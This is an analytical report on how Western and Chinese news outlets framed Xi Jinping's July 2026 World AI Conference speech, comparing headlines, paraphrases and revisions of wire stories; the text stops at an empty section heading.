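# How Western and Chinese media reported Xi Jinping's July 2026 speech at the World AI Conference

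## What Xi said in Shanghai and what surrounded the speech

On 17 July 2026 Xi Jinping, China's president, gave the keynote address at the World AI Conference (WAIC), an annual industry fair and policy gathering in Shanghai. In a short speech, most of it fairly plain, he called for open technology, human control of AI systems and a larger share of the benefits for developing countries. He also celebrated a new intergovernmental body, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries had signed its founding agreement there the day before. News organisations covered the speech within hours, and their accounts differed a good deal. Western outlets variously described it as a conciliatory gesture to Washington, a rebuke or a bid for leadership in AI. Chinese state media (outlets run by the state or the Communist Party) described it as diplomacy that the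 world had welcomed.

### The event

WAIC ran from 17 to 20 July. According to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026), it drew official representatives from 102 countries and international organisations, along with 1,568 experts, 432 of them guest speakers from abroad. Xi was attending in person for the first time, Vaid noted in *China's Xi Jinping calls for AI development cooperation* (2026), a report for the German broadcaster Deutsche Welle. *Xi Jinping says ‘one country’ cannot monopolise AI* (2026), a live page from Hong Kong's South China Morning Post, said his presence signalled that AI had become "a cornerstone of China's geopolitical strategy".

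Four other people spoke at the opening ceremony, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026): President Kassym-Jomart Tokayev of Kazakhstan, Prime Minister Hun Manet of Cambodia, Prime Minister Anutin Charnvirakul of Thailand, and UN Secretary-General António Guterres. The ministry listed no head of a Western government. Xi's main audience was the Global South, a loose name for the developing countries of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

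### The speech from beginning to end

The official English translation of Xi's *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (2026) runs to fewer than 1,500 words. Xi began with the young scholars who first proposed the concept of artificial intelligence at a Dartmouth workshop seventy years earlier. He compared AI to the steam engine, electricity and the internet, then asked four questions: how people can get along with thinking machines, how they can ensure security once algorithms take part in decisions, how governance can keep up with the ethical challenges, and how everyone can benefit from AI while the divide keeps widening.

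The official English translation of Xi's speech uses "security" in the second question. Another translation, *Working Together to Build a Just and Equitable Global Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), which the newsletter Sinocism edited from a draft by the AI model Claude, uses "safety". The Chinese word, *anquan*, can mean either.

Xi did not answer the questions one by one. He offered four "observations" instead, each a paragraph long.

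The first concerned openness. Xi said countries should seize a "rare, historic opportunity" to encourage open source, collaboration and sharing, and should use AI to upgrade old industries and build new ones. He did not specify what should be open. In news reports, "open source" usually refers to open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the numbers that determine how a model behaves) anyone can download and run.

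Xi's second topic was security and human control. He asked for laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response, so that AI is "always under human control". In the next sentence he turned from controlling machines to the conduct of governments, asking countries to oppose "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. A reporter with room for one quotation from the paragraph has to choose between the two requests.

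Xi's third observation was that AI should not erode the diversity of the world's cultures, and that people must shape its values with "humanity's common values". Newsday's *China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI* (2026) includes nothing from this passage. The New York newspaper was republishing a report by the Associated Press (AP), an American news agency whose stories many outlets carry.

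In the fourth, on global governance, Xi endorsed "true multilateralism" and an important role for the United Nations. He wanted countries to coordinate their AI strategies, rules and technical standards, and to agree on a common framework "at an early date". He also urged help for the Global South to prevent "new historical injustice in AI", but did not specify which earlier injustices he meant.

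Xi then turned to China's own record: a new five-year plan, "smart economy" industries worth at least one trillion yuan, and a run of diplomatic initiatives that began with his Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023. This part includes the speech's most quoted line, in which Xi rejected "a solo performance by a single country" in AI and called instead for "a symphony of international cooperation". The line follows a proverb about a single string that cannot make music and comes immediately before the announcement that WAICO has come into being, so in the speech it introduces the new organisation. In the AP report it follows a sentence about American-led restrictions on technology, which makes it read much more like a reply to Washington.

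The pledges came near the end. Over the next five years, Xi said, China will

- provide developing countries with 5,000 places in AI training and seminar programmes;
- develop AI application cooperation centres with six regional bodies: the African Union, the Arab League, ASEAN in Southeast Asia, CELAC in Latin America and the Caribbean, BRICS (a club of large emerging economies) and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization (a Eurasian security grouping);
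- enable 30 countries to use MAZU, a Chinese weather-warning system that runs on AI.

These pledges are modest and partly vague. The training places come to about a thousand a year for the whole developing world. Xi gave no budget, did not say how many centres China would build or where, and did not name the 30 countries.

He closed by returning to risk, saying that AI is advancing at "a staggering speed" and that governments must "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control". Loss of control is the usual term for an AI system acting in ways that people can no longer direct or stop.

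Xi named the United States once, as the site of the Dartmouth workshop. He did not mention Washington, Donald Trump, chips, export controls or any American-led grouping. AP paraphrased him as saying that no single nation should dominate AI, and the South China Morning Post's headline said he ruled out a monopoly, but the words "dominate" and "monopoly" do not appear in the official English text. Both are reasonable interpretations, because the complaint about overstretched security is an old one, as AP noted, and most people in the hall probably knew which country he meant.

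### The setting

Xi could present WAICO as a promise kept because China had proposed it at the same conference a year earlier. There, in July 2025, Premier Li Qiang, the second-ranking figure in the government, said China would help create a world AI cooperation body. *China warns of AI 'monopoly' as US effort quickens*, a Bloomberg story republished by the Malaysian newspaper The Star, quotes his warning that "technological monopoly, controls and restrictions" would turn AI into an exclusive game for a few countries and companies. So a Chinese official did use the word "monopoly", but it was Li in 2025, and he also named no countries.

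Guterres attended the signing of WAICO's founding agreement on 16 July 2026. According to the summary by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), the agreement makes WAICO an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. It follows the purposes of the UN Charter and is meant to promote international cooperation and global governance on AI, so that the technology develops in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction". *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026), from the state news agency Xinhua, reports that Guterres called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative and said that a handful of countries or companies cannot govern AI.

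Many reporters contrasted WAICO with Pax Silica, an American-led initiative to secure the supply chains AI depends on: critical minerals, energy, semiconductors, advanced manufacturing and AI infrastructure. *Tracking Pax Silica's Evolution* (2026), a timeline from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, lists seven first signatories in December 2025: the United States, the United Kingdom, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Israel. In the *Pax Silica Declaration* (2025), published by Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the signatories affirm that a reliable supply chain is "indispensable to our mutual economic security". The European Commission signed for the EU on 25 June, the month before Xi spoke, as it announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026). By August there were 25 signatories.

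The comparison between Pax Silica and WAICO is a little loose, because Pax Silica is about the inputs to AI, such as minerals and chips, while WAICO is about cooperation and rules. WAICO is closer in subject to the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate American-led text that 35 countries backed. ITIF describes that statement as concerned with wider access to AI and its deployment.

Years of American limits on selling advanced chips to China lay behind the line on national security. On 14 July, in the week of the speech, Jeffrey Kessler, the US official in charge of export controls, told a congressional committee that "very few" of Nvidia's H200 chips had reached China, according to a Reuters story published by AsiaOne, *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). Yet the Commerce Department had cleared about ten Chinese firms to buy the chip by May, and more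 since. Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that the department had added no Chinese company to its export control list since October, the longest gap in more than a decade. Nvidia's more sophisticated Blackwell chips were more contentious, and members argued with Kessler over whether Chinese firms could keep any that they had obtained through smuggling or loopholes. AP accurately stated that American restrictions have blocked China from some of the most advanced technology, but its story did not mention that Washington was loosening some of those restrictions at the time.

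American restrictions had also begun to affect AI models themselves. About a month before the speech, the US government abruptly withdrew Fable and Mythos, the leading models of the American company Anthropic, over security concerns. A Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Chinese start-up Moonshot unveils ‘world’s largest’ open AI model Kimi K3* (2026), mentioned the withdrawal. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and is open-weight, so it could serve as an example of the open-source approach Xi praised. Its maker, the Beijing start-up Moonshot, said that its performance approached Fable's. The testing firm Artificial Analysis rated it level with slightly older American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

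Reports disagree on the day Moonshot AI released Kimi K3. Reuters gave Friday 17 July, the day of Xi's speech. *Moonshot AI releases ‘world’s largest open-source model’ Kimi K3* (Zhang, 2026), in the Party-run newspaper Global Times, gives the same date and cites a company post from that day. Xinhua's *Chinese company releases world's largest open-source AI model* (2026) gives Thursday the 16th. *China's Moonshot throws down the gauntlet with Kimi K3* (2026), from the American technology site SiliconANGLE, was online by 7:43 on Friday morning, Shanghai time, so the launch came a few hours or a night before the speech. None of these stories has evidence on whether Moonshot timed the launch for Xi or simply for the conference.

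Relations between the US and Chinese governments were meanwhile warmer than talk of rival camps suggests. Trump had visited Beijing in mid-May. Afterwards the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026), by the Washington research institute Brookings. On 19 May a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson confirmed, in broader terms, an agreement to hold a government dialogue on AI but did not mention a protocol, Xinhua reported in *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

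When Xi spoke, officials were still preparing the first round of the dialogue. That may help to explain why he named no rival, although Li had not named one either in 2025, well before that agreement. The dialogue got a name and a deadline in late September, when the White House said that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November, according to Berkowitz's (2026) Axios report, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*.

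### What a frame is, and what the comparison can show

Journalism scholars call these choices framing. The usual definition comes from a 1993 article by Robert Entman, an American political communication researcher. In his account, a writer frames an event by picking out some aspects of it and making them prominent, in a way that favours a particular definition of the problem, view of its cause, moral judgement or remedy, though not necessarily all four. Checking facts is not enough to detect a frame, because a frame need not contain an error. Detecting one requires comparing the report with the event to see what the writer moved up, reworded or dropped.

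Nearly every sentence about the speech in the Foreign Ministry's summary comes from the official text. The summary keeps the objection to overstretching national security but omits the "solo performance" line, the closing call to prevent loss of control, and the opening reference to Dartmouth, so it does not mention the United States.

Reuters and AP differed more subtly over Pax Silica. AsiaOne's *Xi pitches China as leader of new global AI order* (2026), a Singapore site's copy of the Reuters report, states as fact that Xi pitched China's coalition as a rival to Pax Silica, and notes that he avoided naming Washington. AP attributed the comparison to George Chen, a consultant at The Asia Group, who said that people can view WAICO as China's answer to the American initiative. AP's version is easier to defend from the text because Xi never mentioned Pax Silica, but Reuters was describing the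 speech's purpose, which the text can do little to settle.

The comparison of coverage rests on named reports like these, most of them from 16 to 28 July 2026. Because they are not a statistical sample, they can show that a particular outlet printed, moved or left out a line, but not what share of Western or Chinese outlets did the same. Outlets that republish news agency stories often write their own headlines and may cut the text, so a sentence missing from one newspaper's copy is weak evidence about what the agency sent out. AP's English for Xi's words also differs slightly from the official translation, with "historical injustice" where the official text has "new historical injustice". Such a small difference may come from hurried translation and is not enough to show bias.

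## How one Associated Press report ran under different headlines

Fortune, PBS and NPR all published the same Associated Press report on Xi's speech, by Han Guan Ng and Chan Ho-him, under different headlines. NPR, the American public radio network, published it before the other two, with a headline that mentioned both Xi's call for a global effort and American curbs on China. On 17 July 2026, Fortune, an American business magazine, ran it under a headline saying Xi had offered the world an "olive branch", and PBS, the American public television network, ran it under one saying he had chided the United States. AP revised the report overnight, US time, and NPR's headline differs from PBS's mainly because NPR picked up the story before the revision.

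Fortune ran the AP report as Ng and Chan's *Xi offers AI olive branch to the world* (2026), and PBS ran it as Ng and Chan's *China's Xi calls for more global efforts to guide AI* (2026). Both versions end with the same note, which places Chan in Hong Kong and credits a third AP writer, Ken Moritsugu, in Beijing. NPR credited only AP, but its text matches the ABC News version, which names Ng and Chan. Both have a stray comma before the full stop after "SuperPoD", the name of a Huawei computing system. Fortune and PBS share a different error, "a visit by U.S. President Donald Trump's to Beijing".

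A shared story number and the times on one station's page connect the early text with the later one. The file name of ABC's photograph contains a 32-character story number that also appears in the photo links on Netscape's copy of the longer text. The page of WGAU, a radio station in Georgia, shows that a single story was first published at 1:38 AM Eastern time and updated at 3:45 AM. Shanghai is twelve hours ahead, so AP's first version went out in the early afternoon there, after Xi's morning speech.

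Two days later, the New Zealand site 1News ran the longer text under the headline *China's Xi chides US for its curbs on tech and AI sharing* (Associated Press, 2026).

| Outlet | Time (US Eastern) | Headline | AP text |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC News | 17 July, 1:38 AM | "China's Xi calls for step up of global effort in AI" | Early |
| NPR | 17 July, 3:17 AM | "China's Xi calls for step up of global effort … as US curbs squeeze China's tech access" | Early |
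| Fortune | 17 July, 11:37 AM | "Xi offers AI olive branch to the world, calling for 'symphony of global cooperation'" | Later |
| PBS | 17 July, 1:07 PM | "China's Xi calls for more global efforts … chides U.S. for its curbs on tech sharing" | Later |
| 1News | 19 July (New Zealand date) | "China's Xi chides US for its curbs on tech and AI sharing" | Later |

### What AP changed at 3:45 AM

NPR used AP's original headline. The Winnipeg Free Press, a Canadian daily, had the same words at 1:42 AM, four minutes after AP's first version and an hour and a half before NPR. At 3:45 AM AP replaced both the headline and the text. WGAU, Netscape and the Durango Herald, a Colorado newspaper, all show the new "chides US" headline at that time, and the Herald's web address still contains the older one. NPR had published its copy 28 minutes earlier. If its editors had waited half an hour, they would probably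 have received the headline that PBS used that afternoon.

ABC's neutral headline may not have been deliberate either. It is AP's first headline cut at the comma, which removed the half about American curbs and with it any mention of the United States. The wording in ABC's web address still ends with "ai-us", apparently left over from the missing half. The Australian Associated Press, a separate agency, ran the early text under the same short headline, so either AP supplied the short version or both newsrooms cut it in the same obvious place.

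The summary lines differ more than the headlines. ABC's is about Xi's promise to support other countries, including developing ones. NPR's, which its site supplies for search results and shared links, is AP's sentence about American restrictions blocking China from advanced technology. Both accompany the same article of about 400 words. Someone at NPR may have chosen that sentence, or publishing software may have selected it.

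AP's first headline presented American curbs as background to Xi's speech. Its second made the stronger claim that Xi rebuked the United States for them. AP did not change the quotation behind that claim, in which Xi asks countries to oppose overstretching national security. "Chides" and "curbs on tech sharing" are AP's interpretation, since Xi named nobody and did not specify which security measures he had in mind. The interpretation is sensible, but someone who read only the headline would expect Xi to have mentioned the United States in his complaint.

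Most of the revision went into the article's second half. The later text is more than half as long again as the early one, and AP used most of the extra space for the competition between China and the United States. It added

- Pax Silica and a list of its signatories, with a comparison to WAICO by the consultant George Chen;
- the US-Chinese agreement to hold a dialogue on AI;
- the new Chinese models Kimi K3 and GLM-5.2, the second from the company Zhipu;
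- the dispute over "distillation", which means training one AI model on the outputs of a stronger one. American politicians and companies, Anthropic among them, accuse Chinese developers of doing this illicitly, and Beijing calls the claim "groundless".

AP added only one quotation from the speech, about "historical injustice in AI". It also changed "tech race" to "rivalry" in the second paragraph and added subheadings. One subheading describes the new cooperation body as "seen as response to the U.S.", a view that only Chen expresses in the article.

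The early version mainly covered what Xi had proposed and promised, with one sentence on American restrictions. The later version followed the same proposals with a long account of the rivalry between the United States and China. Readers couldn't tell from either page that another version existed, so a researcher comparing NPR with PBS might easily conclude that PBS cared more about the rivalry.

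The WGAU page mixes three headlines. Its web address contains words from AP's first headline, and the page itself shows AP's second headline with the later text. The browser tab shows a third headline, which mentions "global AI rules amid US tech restrictions".

NPR does not seem to have used the later text. Stealth Edit Watch, a site that records changes to published news stories, logged that NPR added the story to a special series called "U.S. vs. China: Inside a great power rivalry" without changing the article. The tracker is the only evidence for this label, which does not appear on the copy published by KNPR, a public radio station in Las Vegas. If the tracker is right, NPR put the version of AP's report with the least about the rivalry into a series about the rivalry. This shows only where NPR filed the story, so its own radio segment of 20 July is better evidence of how its journalists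 understood the speech.

### Whether "olive branch" fits the article

The phrase "olive branch" appears in Fortune's headline but not in the article. The copies on PBS, WGAU, Netscape and 1News contain no similar phrase, so Fortune probably added it.

The "olive branch" in Fortune's headline means an offer of peace, usually to an opponent. The offers in the article are Xi's pledges to developing countries and regional bodies. These pledges suit a headline about generosity, as does the symphony quotation in the headline's second half. They suit one about peacemaking less well, because China had no quarrel over AI with the African Union or the Arab League. Its quarrel was with the United States, the target of Xi's complaint about national security, which Fortune's headline omits. The closest thing in the article to a peace offer to Washington is the agreement on a dialogue, which the two governments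 had reached before Xi spoke.

Fortune's headline is therefore about half right. It is also more careful than it may look, since Fortune wrote that Xi offered the olive branch "to the world" and did not claim that he was courting the Trump administration.

1News kept the rebuke from AP's headline and dropped the first part, the appeal for global efforts, while Fortune did the reverse. The two articles are the same apart from New Zealand spellings, small edits and video captions in the 1News version. Because the text hardly varies, comparing these two outlets isolates the effect of the headline better than any comparison between NPR and PBS can.

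PBS kept AP's headline but inserted links to two other stories, one about Xi presenting China's industrialisation as a model for developing nations and one about China's retaliation for American sanctions on its technology companies. The second link comes straight after the promise of training places, so PBS readers see the trade conflict mentioned in the middle of Xi's pledges. The links are a small change and may only reflect which recent stories on China were available.

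An outlet's own byline does not guarantee an independent headline either. Euronews' *Xi urges united global AI push* (2026) appeared under the name of its journalist Una Hajdari a little over two hours after AP had dropped its first headline. Both versions of the Euronews headline end with "squeeze China's tech access", as AP's first headline did. The Irish Examiner, by contrast, ran AP's early text under a headline that left out the United States, *Chinese president calls for global governance effort over AI*.

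### "Dominated" and "monopolise"

News organisations also used different verbs to paraphrase Xi's most quoted line. In the official English version, AI development should not be "a solo performance by a single country". AP reported him as saying that AI should not be "dominated by any single nation". Agence France-Presse (AFP) also used "dominated" in the headline and first sentence of Ehret's *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country* (2026). The Jakarta Post had put that report online by 11:40 am Shanghai time, two hours before AP's first version.

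RTHK, Hong Kong's public broadcaster, published *No single country should dominate AI* (2026) even earlier, at 11:09. This makes it hard to attribute the word "dominate" to Western bias. It may have spread from an early news alert, or several journalists may have chosen the same obvious word. The apparent wide agreement is also partly repetition, since Gulf Times' *China's Xi says AI should not be dominated by one country* (2026), published in Qatar two days later, is AFP's story under AFP's headline.

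The solo performance is a metaphor, so any paraphrase has to interpret it. It could mean that no country should control AI alone, or that no country can develop AI well on its own. The proverb about a single string, just before it, suggests the second meaning. "Dominated" conveys only the first. It is still a fair paraphrase, because a soloist has the stage to himself and the request not to put one country's security above that of others expresses a similar grievance. AP and AFP also printed the quotation, so their readers could check. But the presentation is slightly misleading. Each report attributes the paraphrase to Xi and gives the quotation further down, so a reader could think he made two separate statements.

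"Monopolise" accurately summarises the Chinese government's position, but as a report of Xi's words it is more of a stretch than "dominate", though not an unreasonable one. The technology site The Next Web used it in the headline *Xi tells World AI Conference no single country should monopolise AI*, but the article opens with the official quotation and does not repeat the verb. The South China Morning Post used it in the title that appears when readers share its live page. The word is closer to the solo metaphor than "dominate" is, since a soloist and a monopolist both exclude everyone else. But it also suggests markets and ownership, which Xi's sentence does not mention, and it makes him sound more like Li Qiang, who had warned of "technological monopoly" a year earlier.

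The headline on the South China Morning Post's page itself goes further, describing Xi as opposing "'one country' rule in AI". "Rule" implies that one state governs the others, a stronger idea than playing alone. The newspaper also put "one country" in quotation marks, although the official English version says "a single country", so it may have been translating from the Chinese.

The Chinese text partly supports AP. Xi spoke of a *duzou*, a solo, by *mou ge guojia*, which literally means "a certain country" or "some country". Chinese speakers can use the phrase for no particular country or for one they would rather not name. The official translation, "a single country", loses some of the suggestion that a specific country is meant, and AP's "any single country" loses nearly all of it. AP's quotation is therefore milder than the original, even though its later headline is blunter. AP's "global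 cooperation" is closer to the Chinese than the official "international cooperation". These differences suggest that AP worked from the Chinese or from a live interpreter.

### Where the agencies did differ

AP and AFP covered the speech separately, and comparing their articles is more informative than comparing headlines on one article. AFP quoted Xi's demand that AI remain "under human control", which AP left out of both versions of its report. The agencies also explained his complaint about national security differently.

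AP explained Xi's sentence by citing American-led restrictions on China's access to advanced technology. AFP instead cited restrictions that the United States and the European Union have placed on Chinese technology imports on security grounds. The German broadcaster DW gave the same background as AFP but described the restrictions more clearly, as curbs on "tech imports from China". Xi mentioned neither kind of restriction, and his sentence covers both. An editor who had only AFP's report would have had little reason to write that Xi was chiding Washington over technology sharing, and might have mentioned Europe in the headline instead.

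ABC, NPR and PBS should therefore count as one source on the speech, since they ran two versions of the same AP report from the same night. Fortune and 1News chose their own emphasis, but a headline writer working from AP's article probably made that choice in each case, so it is weak evidence of what either newsroom thought Xi had said.

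## Western reports of a Chinese bid for leadership

On 17 July AFP reported in a headline, which the Bangladeshi news agency BSS ran the same day, that Xi had said no single country should dominate AI. Reuters reported in its headline that he had pitched China as "leader of new global AI order, challenging US dominance". The two headlines almost contradict each other, though both agencies were covering the same short speech. AFP paraphrased one line, about the solo performance. Reuters summarised what it took to be the purpose of the whole speech, which is harder to check. *Full text* (Xi, 2026), the official English version, does not contain the words "lead", "leader" or "leadership".

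Within four days, Semafor, NPR, Bloomberg and Deutsche Welle (DW) had all focused their coverage on some form of Chinese leadership in AI. They had reasonable grounds, but they did not all mean the same thing by leadership. China might lead by writing the rules for AI, by supplying most of the world's models or by speaking for developing countries. The speech supports some of these readings much better than others.

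### What Reuters added to the speech

The news agency itself wrote the leadership headline, unlike Fortune's reference to an olive branch. AsiaOne, the Pakistani broadcaster Aaj and the Italian magazine Internazionale ran the agency's headline word for word.

Most of the facts in the Western reports of a Chinese bid for leadership are accurate. Reuters reported Xi's comparison of AI with the steam engine and electricity, his praise of open source and his description of WAICO as a milestone. It named four of the six regional bodies that China will work with, and added that Beijing already has significant influence in them. It left out the Arab League and the Shanghai Cooperation Organization, although the Shanghai organization has its secretariat in Beijing and would have been the best example of that influence.

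Reuters told the leadership story in the sentences connecting these facts, writing that Xi cast Beijing as a "champion", challenged American influence over the rules for AI, and pitched China's coalition as a rival to Pax Silica. Xi said none of this. "Cast" and "pitched" are convenient verbs for a reporter because they present the purpose of a speech as something the speaker did on stage. Using them is legitimate, since politicians do give speeches for a purpose and an agency that only transcribed them would be of little use. But readers can't check "pitched" against a transcript as they can "said".

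Reuters did signal that the rivalry was an inference by adding that Xi avoided naming Washington. This is accurate, though "avoided" also implies that he had the American government in mind and chose not to say so.

Reuters wrote that Xi's remarks framed China's open-source models as a global public good, an inference that combines two separate passages of his Shanghai speech. In one, Xi said that China provides "international public goods relating to AI", but the examples he gave were diplomatic: a UN resolution, an action plan, a cooperation initiative and WAICO. In the other, he praised open source without mentioning Chinese models. China has taken the combined position elsewhere. According to Reuters, it had promoted its cheap open models at a UN meeting the week before as a way to narrow global gaps.

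A Reuters subheading quotes the consultant George Chen's phrase "lead the world" directly above several paragraphs about Xi's promises, so a hurried reader would probably attribute it to Xi. Chen told Reuters that China would lead in both AI technology and standards, and described this as Xi's message. AP had also relied on Chen, for its comparison of WAICO with Pax Silica. The two agencies' agreement about the purpose of the speech therefore comes partly from quoting the same source.

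Aaj's copy seems to be an earlier, shorter version of the Reuters report. Chen is the only analyst in it, and he also says the speech can be read as a warning that China will let nobody tell it what to do with AI. Reuters later dropped the warning and added a second consultant, Alfredo Montufar-Helu of Ankura China Advisors. It also added a commentary from Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV, which had said the day before the speech that China wanted to build "another order". The commentary supports the headline much better than Chen's remark does, because the word "order" comes from the Chinese side, but the headline was in place before Reuters added the quotation.

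### How the claim grew as others repeated it

Semafor, an American news site, published a one-paragraph summary, *Xi Jinping casts himself as leader of new AI world order* (2026), less than three hours after AsiaOne published the full Reuters report. The summary's wording is so close to the Reuters text that Reuters was almost certainly the source, and every difference makes the claim stronger.

Reuters said Xi cast Beijing as a champion, while Semafor's headline said he cast himself as a leader. Reuters wrote that he used the conference to challenge American influence over the rules, which Semafor turned into "vowing to challenge US dominance of the sector". Xi made no such vow. He also asked countries to prevent new historical injustice. Reuters said he warned against its emergence, but Semafor said he warned that injustices "were emerging". Semafor also dropped the clause about Xi not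 naming Washington. Probably nobody at Semafor meant to change the meaning. Someone shortened a sentence that was already an interpretation, and the qualifications were the easiest words to cut.

Semafor reported that American systems remain the most advanced, but that experts think China's lead in other layers of the technology, including "abundant access to chips and energy", could give its companies an advantage. The claim about chips is doubtful. Zheng (2026) reported in *China narrows AI gap, challenges US influence*, an analysis for DW, that American export controls still leave Chinese companies short of advanced AI hardware.

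StratNews Global's *Xi Pitches China As Champion Of New Global AI Order*, on an Indian site, replaced Reuters' "leader" with the milder "champion" and put a question mark after the subheading about leading the world. TaiwanPlus' *China Challenges US Dominance at Global AI Conference*, a television report from Taiwan, narrated the Reuters sentence on Pax Silica almost word for word but left out its final qualification.

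In DW's news report of 17 July, Vaid credited both Reuters and AFP and mixed their accounts. The opening sentence says Xi told the forum that no single country should dominate the AI industry, much as AFP had reported. The summary above it says he shared a vision of AI diplomacy "to challenge US dominance", much as Reuters had. The headline mentions only cooperation. A photo caption wrongly says Xi wanted to keep China from suffering new historical injustices. He was talking about the Global South, as Vaid's text correctly states. The mistake makes Xi sound aggrieved on China's behalf, when he was presenting China as helping other countries.

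### NPR and the contest for influence

NPR carried AP's report on its website on the day of the speech. On 20 July it broadcast *Who should regulate global AI?* (Ruwitch, 2026), a conversation between host Juana Summers and John Ruwitch, an NPR correspondent who covers China. Summers opened by saying China had come out swinging and was trying to position itself as the global AI leader. Ruwitch told her that Xi had cast China as "a country that wants to lead, really". He then summarised China's position in his own words: the world needs to work on AI together, there needs to be leadership, "and we're here to do it".

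That paraphrase is much blunter than anything in the speech. Xi's closest statement was that China is "ready to work with all parties". Ruwitch did not quote Xi, so listeners could not compare the paraphrase with his words.

Ruwitch's account depends on a contrast with Washington. He said the Trump administration had been fairly disengaged from global regulation of AI and disliked the idea of other countries telling American companies what to do. This is fair as far as regulation goes, but he didn't mention that the United States was also building groups of countries, through Pax Silica and the AI Opportunity Statement. American officials had also attended the UN meeting the week before, where, according to Reuters, they argued that too much regulation could hinder innovation. Washington was therefore taking part in the debate about rules, though it opposed most of them.

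The first expert Ruwitch quoted was Samm Sacks, a senior fellow at the American think tank New America. She called the events in Shanghai a "propaganda win" for China at a time when the United States had "created a void in global leadership". Her claim is narrower than NPR's headline that China is making a play for leadership. She described a gain in reputation, which she attributed largely to American absence, and did not say that WAICO would govern anything.

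She had attended the conference, and wrote about it quite differently for DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of short comments by specialists published by a Stanford University project. There she described the heat, the small motors that move robots' fingers, and panels on whether AI agents (systems that carry out tasks on their own) should have legal liability. In a food court she watched an elderly woman put up her fists beside a humanoid robot and a boxing ring, and she offered the scene as a counterpoint to talk of a battle for AI supremacy. None of this conflicts with what she told NPR, where Ruwitch had asked her about the United States not being part of China's plans and used her answer. But someone who had heard her only on the radio would think of her as mainly a commentator on the rivalry.

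The other expert, Lee Tiedrich of Duke University, spoke about evaluation standards, which are agreed methods for testing what an AI model can do and how dangerous it is. She said that if the United States does not invest in them and lead, "somebody else is going to do it". She did not name China in the words NPR broadcast, but Ruwitch said in his next sentence that China was trying to be that somebody.

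He gave no example of a Chinese evaluation standard, and Xi mentioned technical standards only once, in a list. Still, the worry is plausible. Some of the Shanghai panels Sacks attended discussed which technical standards should apply when agents from different countries interact. In the same forum, Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, a research firm, expected Beijing to step up testing of models before their release. A government that tests many powerful models will develop methods that others can copy. The United States was also moving toward government testing. Ruwitch noted that the administration had begun to vet advanced models for cybersecurity risks.

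Ruwitch said in the segment that journalists had written a great deal about the two countries' contest over who has the best technology. He took Sacks to mean that China was sidestepping that contest and seeking influence instead, by leading a group of countries, talking about regulation and finding new markets for Chinese AI.

Influence can be judged by how many governments join the organisation in Shanghai, whose models their companies use and whose rules they copy. Test results and computing power are the evidence in a contest over technology, where it makes no difference whether Washington joins. A country can gain influence with models that are second best but cheap. It can also gain influence simply because its rival is absent, which explains why Washington's disengagement matters so much in NPR's account.

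"Sidestepping" is too strong, since Chinese influence is growing partly because the technology has become good enough to compete. Advisor Perspectives (2026), an American site for financial advisers, republished a Bloomberg report of 18 July with figures from OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers buy access to many companies' models. Chinese models handled 63 per cent of American firms' traffic there in the first week of July, up from less than 10 per cent a year before. The figure leaves out firms that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so it overstates China's share of the American market, perhaps by a lot.

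Bloomberg connected technology and influence before NPR did. Its article *Xi bets on open-source AI to challenge US dominance* (2026), in the version the Indian site ThePrint published on the day of the speech, opened by presenting Xi's attendance as a sign that the competition is as much about geopolitical influence as about technology.

### What happened to Xi's sentence on standards

Several of these reports rely on the same sentence in the speech. Xi said that "we", meaning countries in general, should coordinate their AI strategies, governance rules and technical standards to form a "consensus-based" global framework.

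Reuters turned this into a vision in which China would be "leading global efforts to create standards". Zheng, writing for DW four days after the speech, said Xi had expressed an ambition to take a leading role in setting standards. Bloomberg changed Xi's sentence most. Its 18 July report said he had used his keynote to champion WAICO, "pledging to align global AI rules and technical standards", and then quoted the end of his sentence, about benefiting humanity.

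Xi was saying there what all countries ought to do, not making a pledge. In the previous sentence he recognised the important role of the United Nations, and he did not mention WAICO until several paragraphs later. Bloomberg left out the middle of the sentence, including the words "consensus-based", and attached the rest to the new organisation. A reader would conclude that Xi had promised to align the world's rules through a body that China founded. He may well hope for that, but his proposal was vaguer and more collective.

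Bloomberg nevertheless had better evidence of a Chinese ambition to write rules than Reuters or NPR did. It quoted Gu Lingyu, an AI researcher at Peking University, as saying that China's voice in international rule-making "does not yet match its strength". Gu thought that telling the story of its open-source work well would help China shape how the world governs open source. The remarks come from a roundtable in an official journal of China's Supreme People's Court. Gu does not speak for Xi, but said directly what Western reporters were trying to infer from the speech. This makes it easier to accept Bloomberg's opening statement that Xi was staking a claim on shaping AI's global rules.

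Zheng acknowledged that Xi did not openly refer to the United States, but called the effort to challenge American dominance "unmistakable". Zheng also reported Xi as announcing that WAICO had attracted 29 countries, but that number is not in the speech. An early version of the Reuters report included it in a sentence beginning "Xi said", so the mistake may have started there.

### Three American headlines

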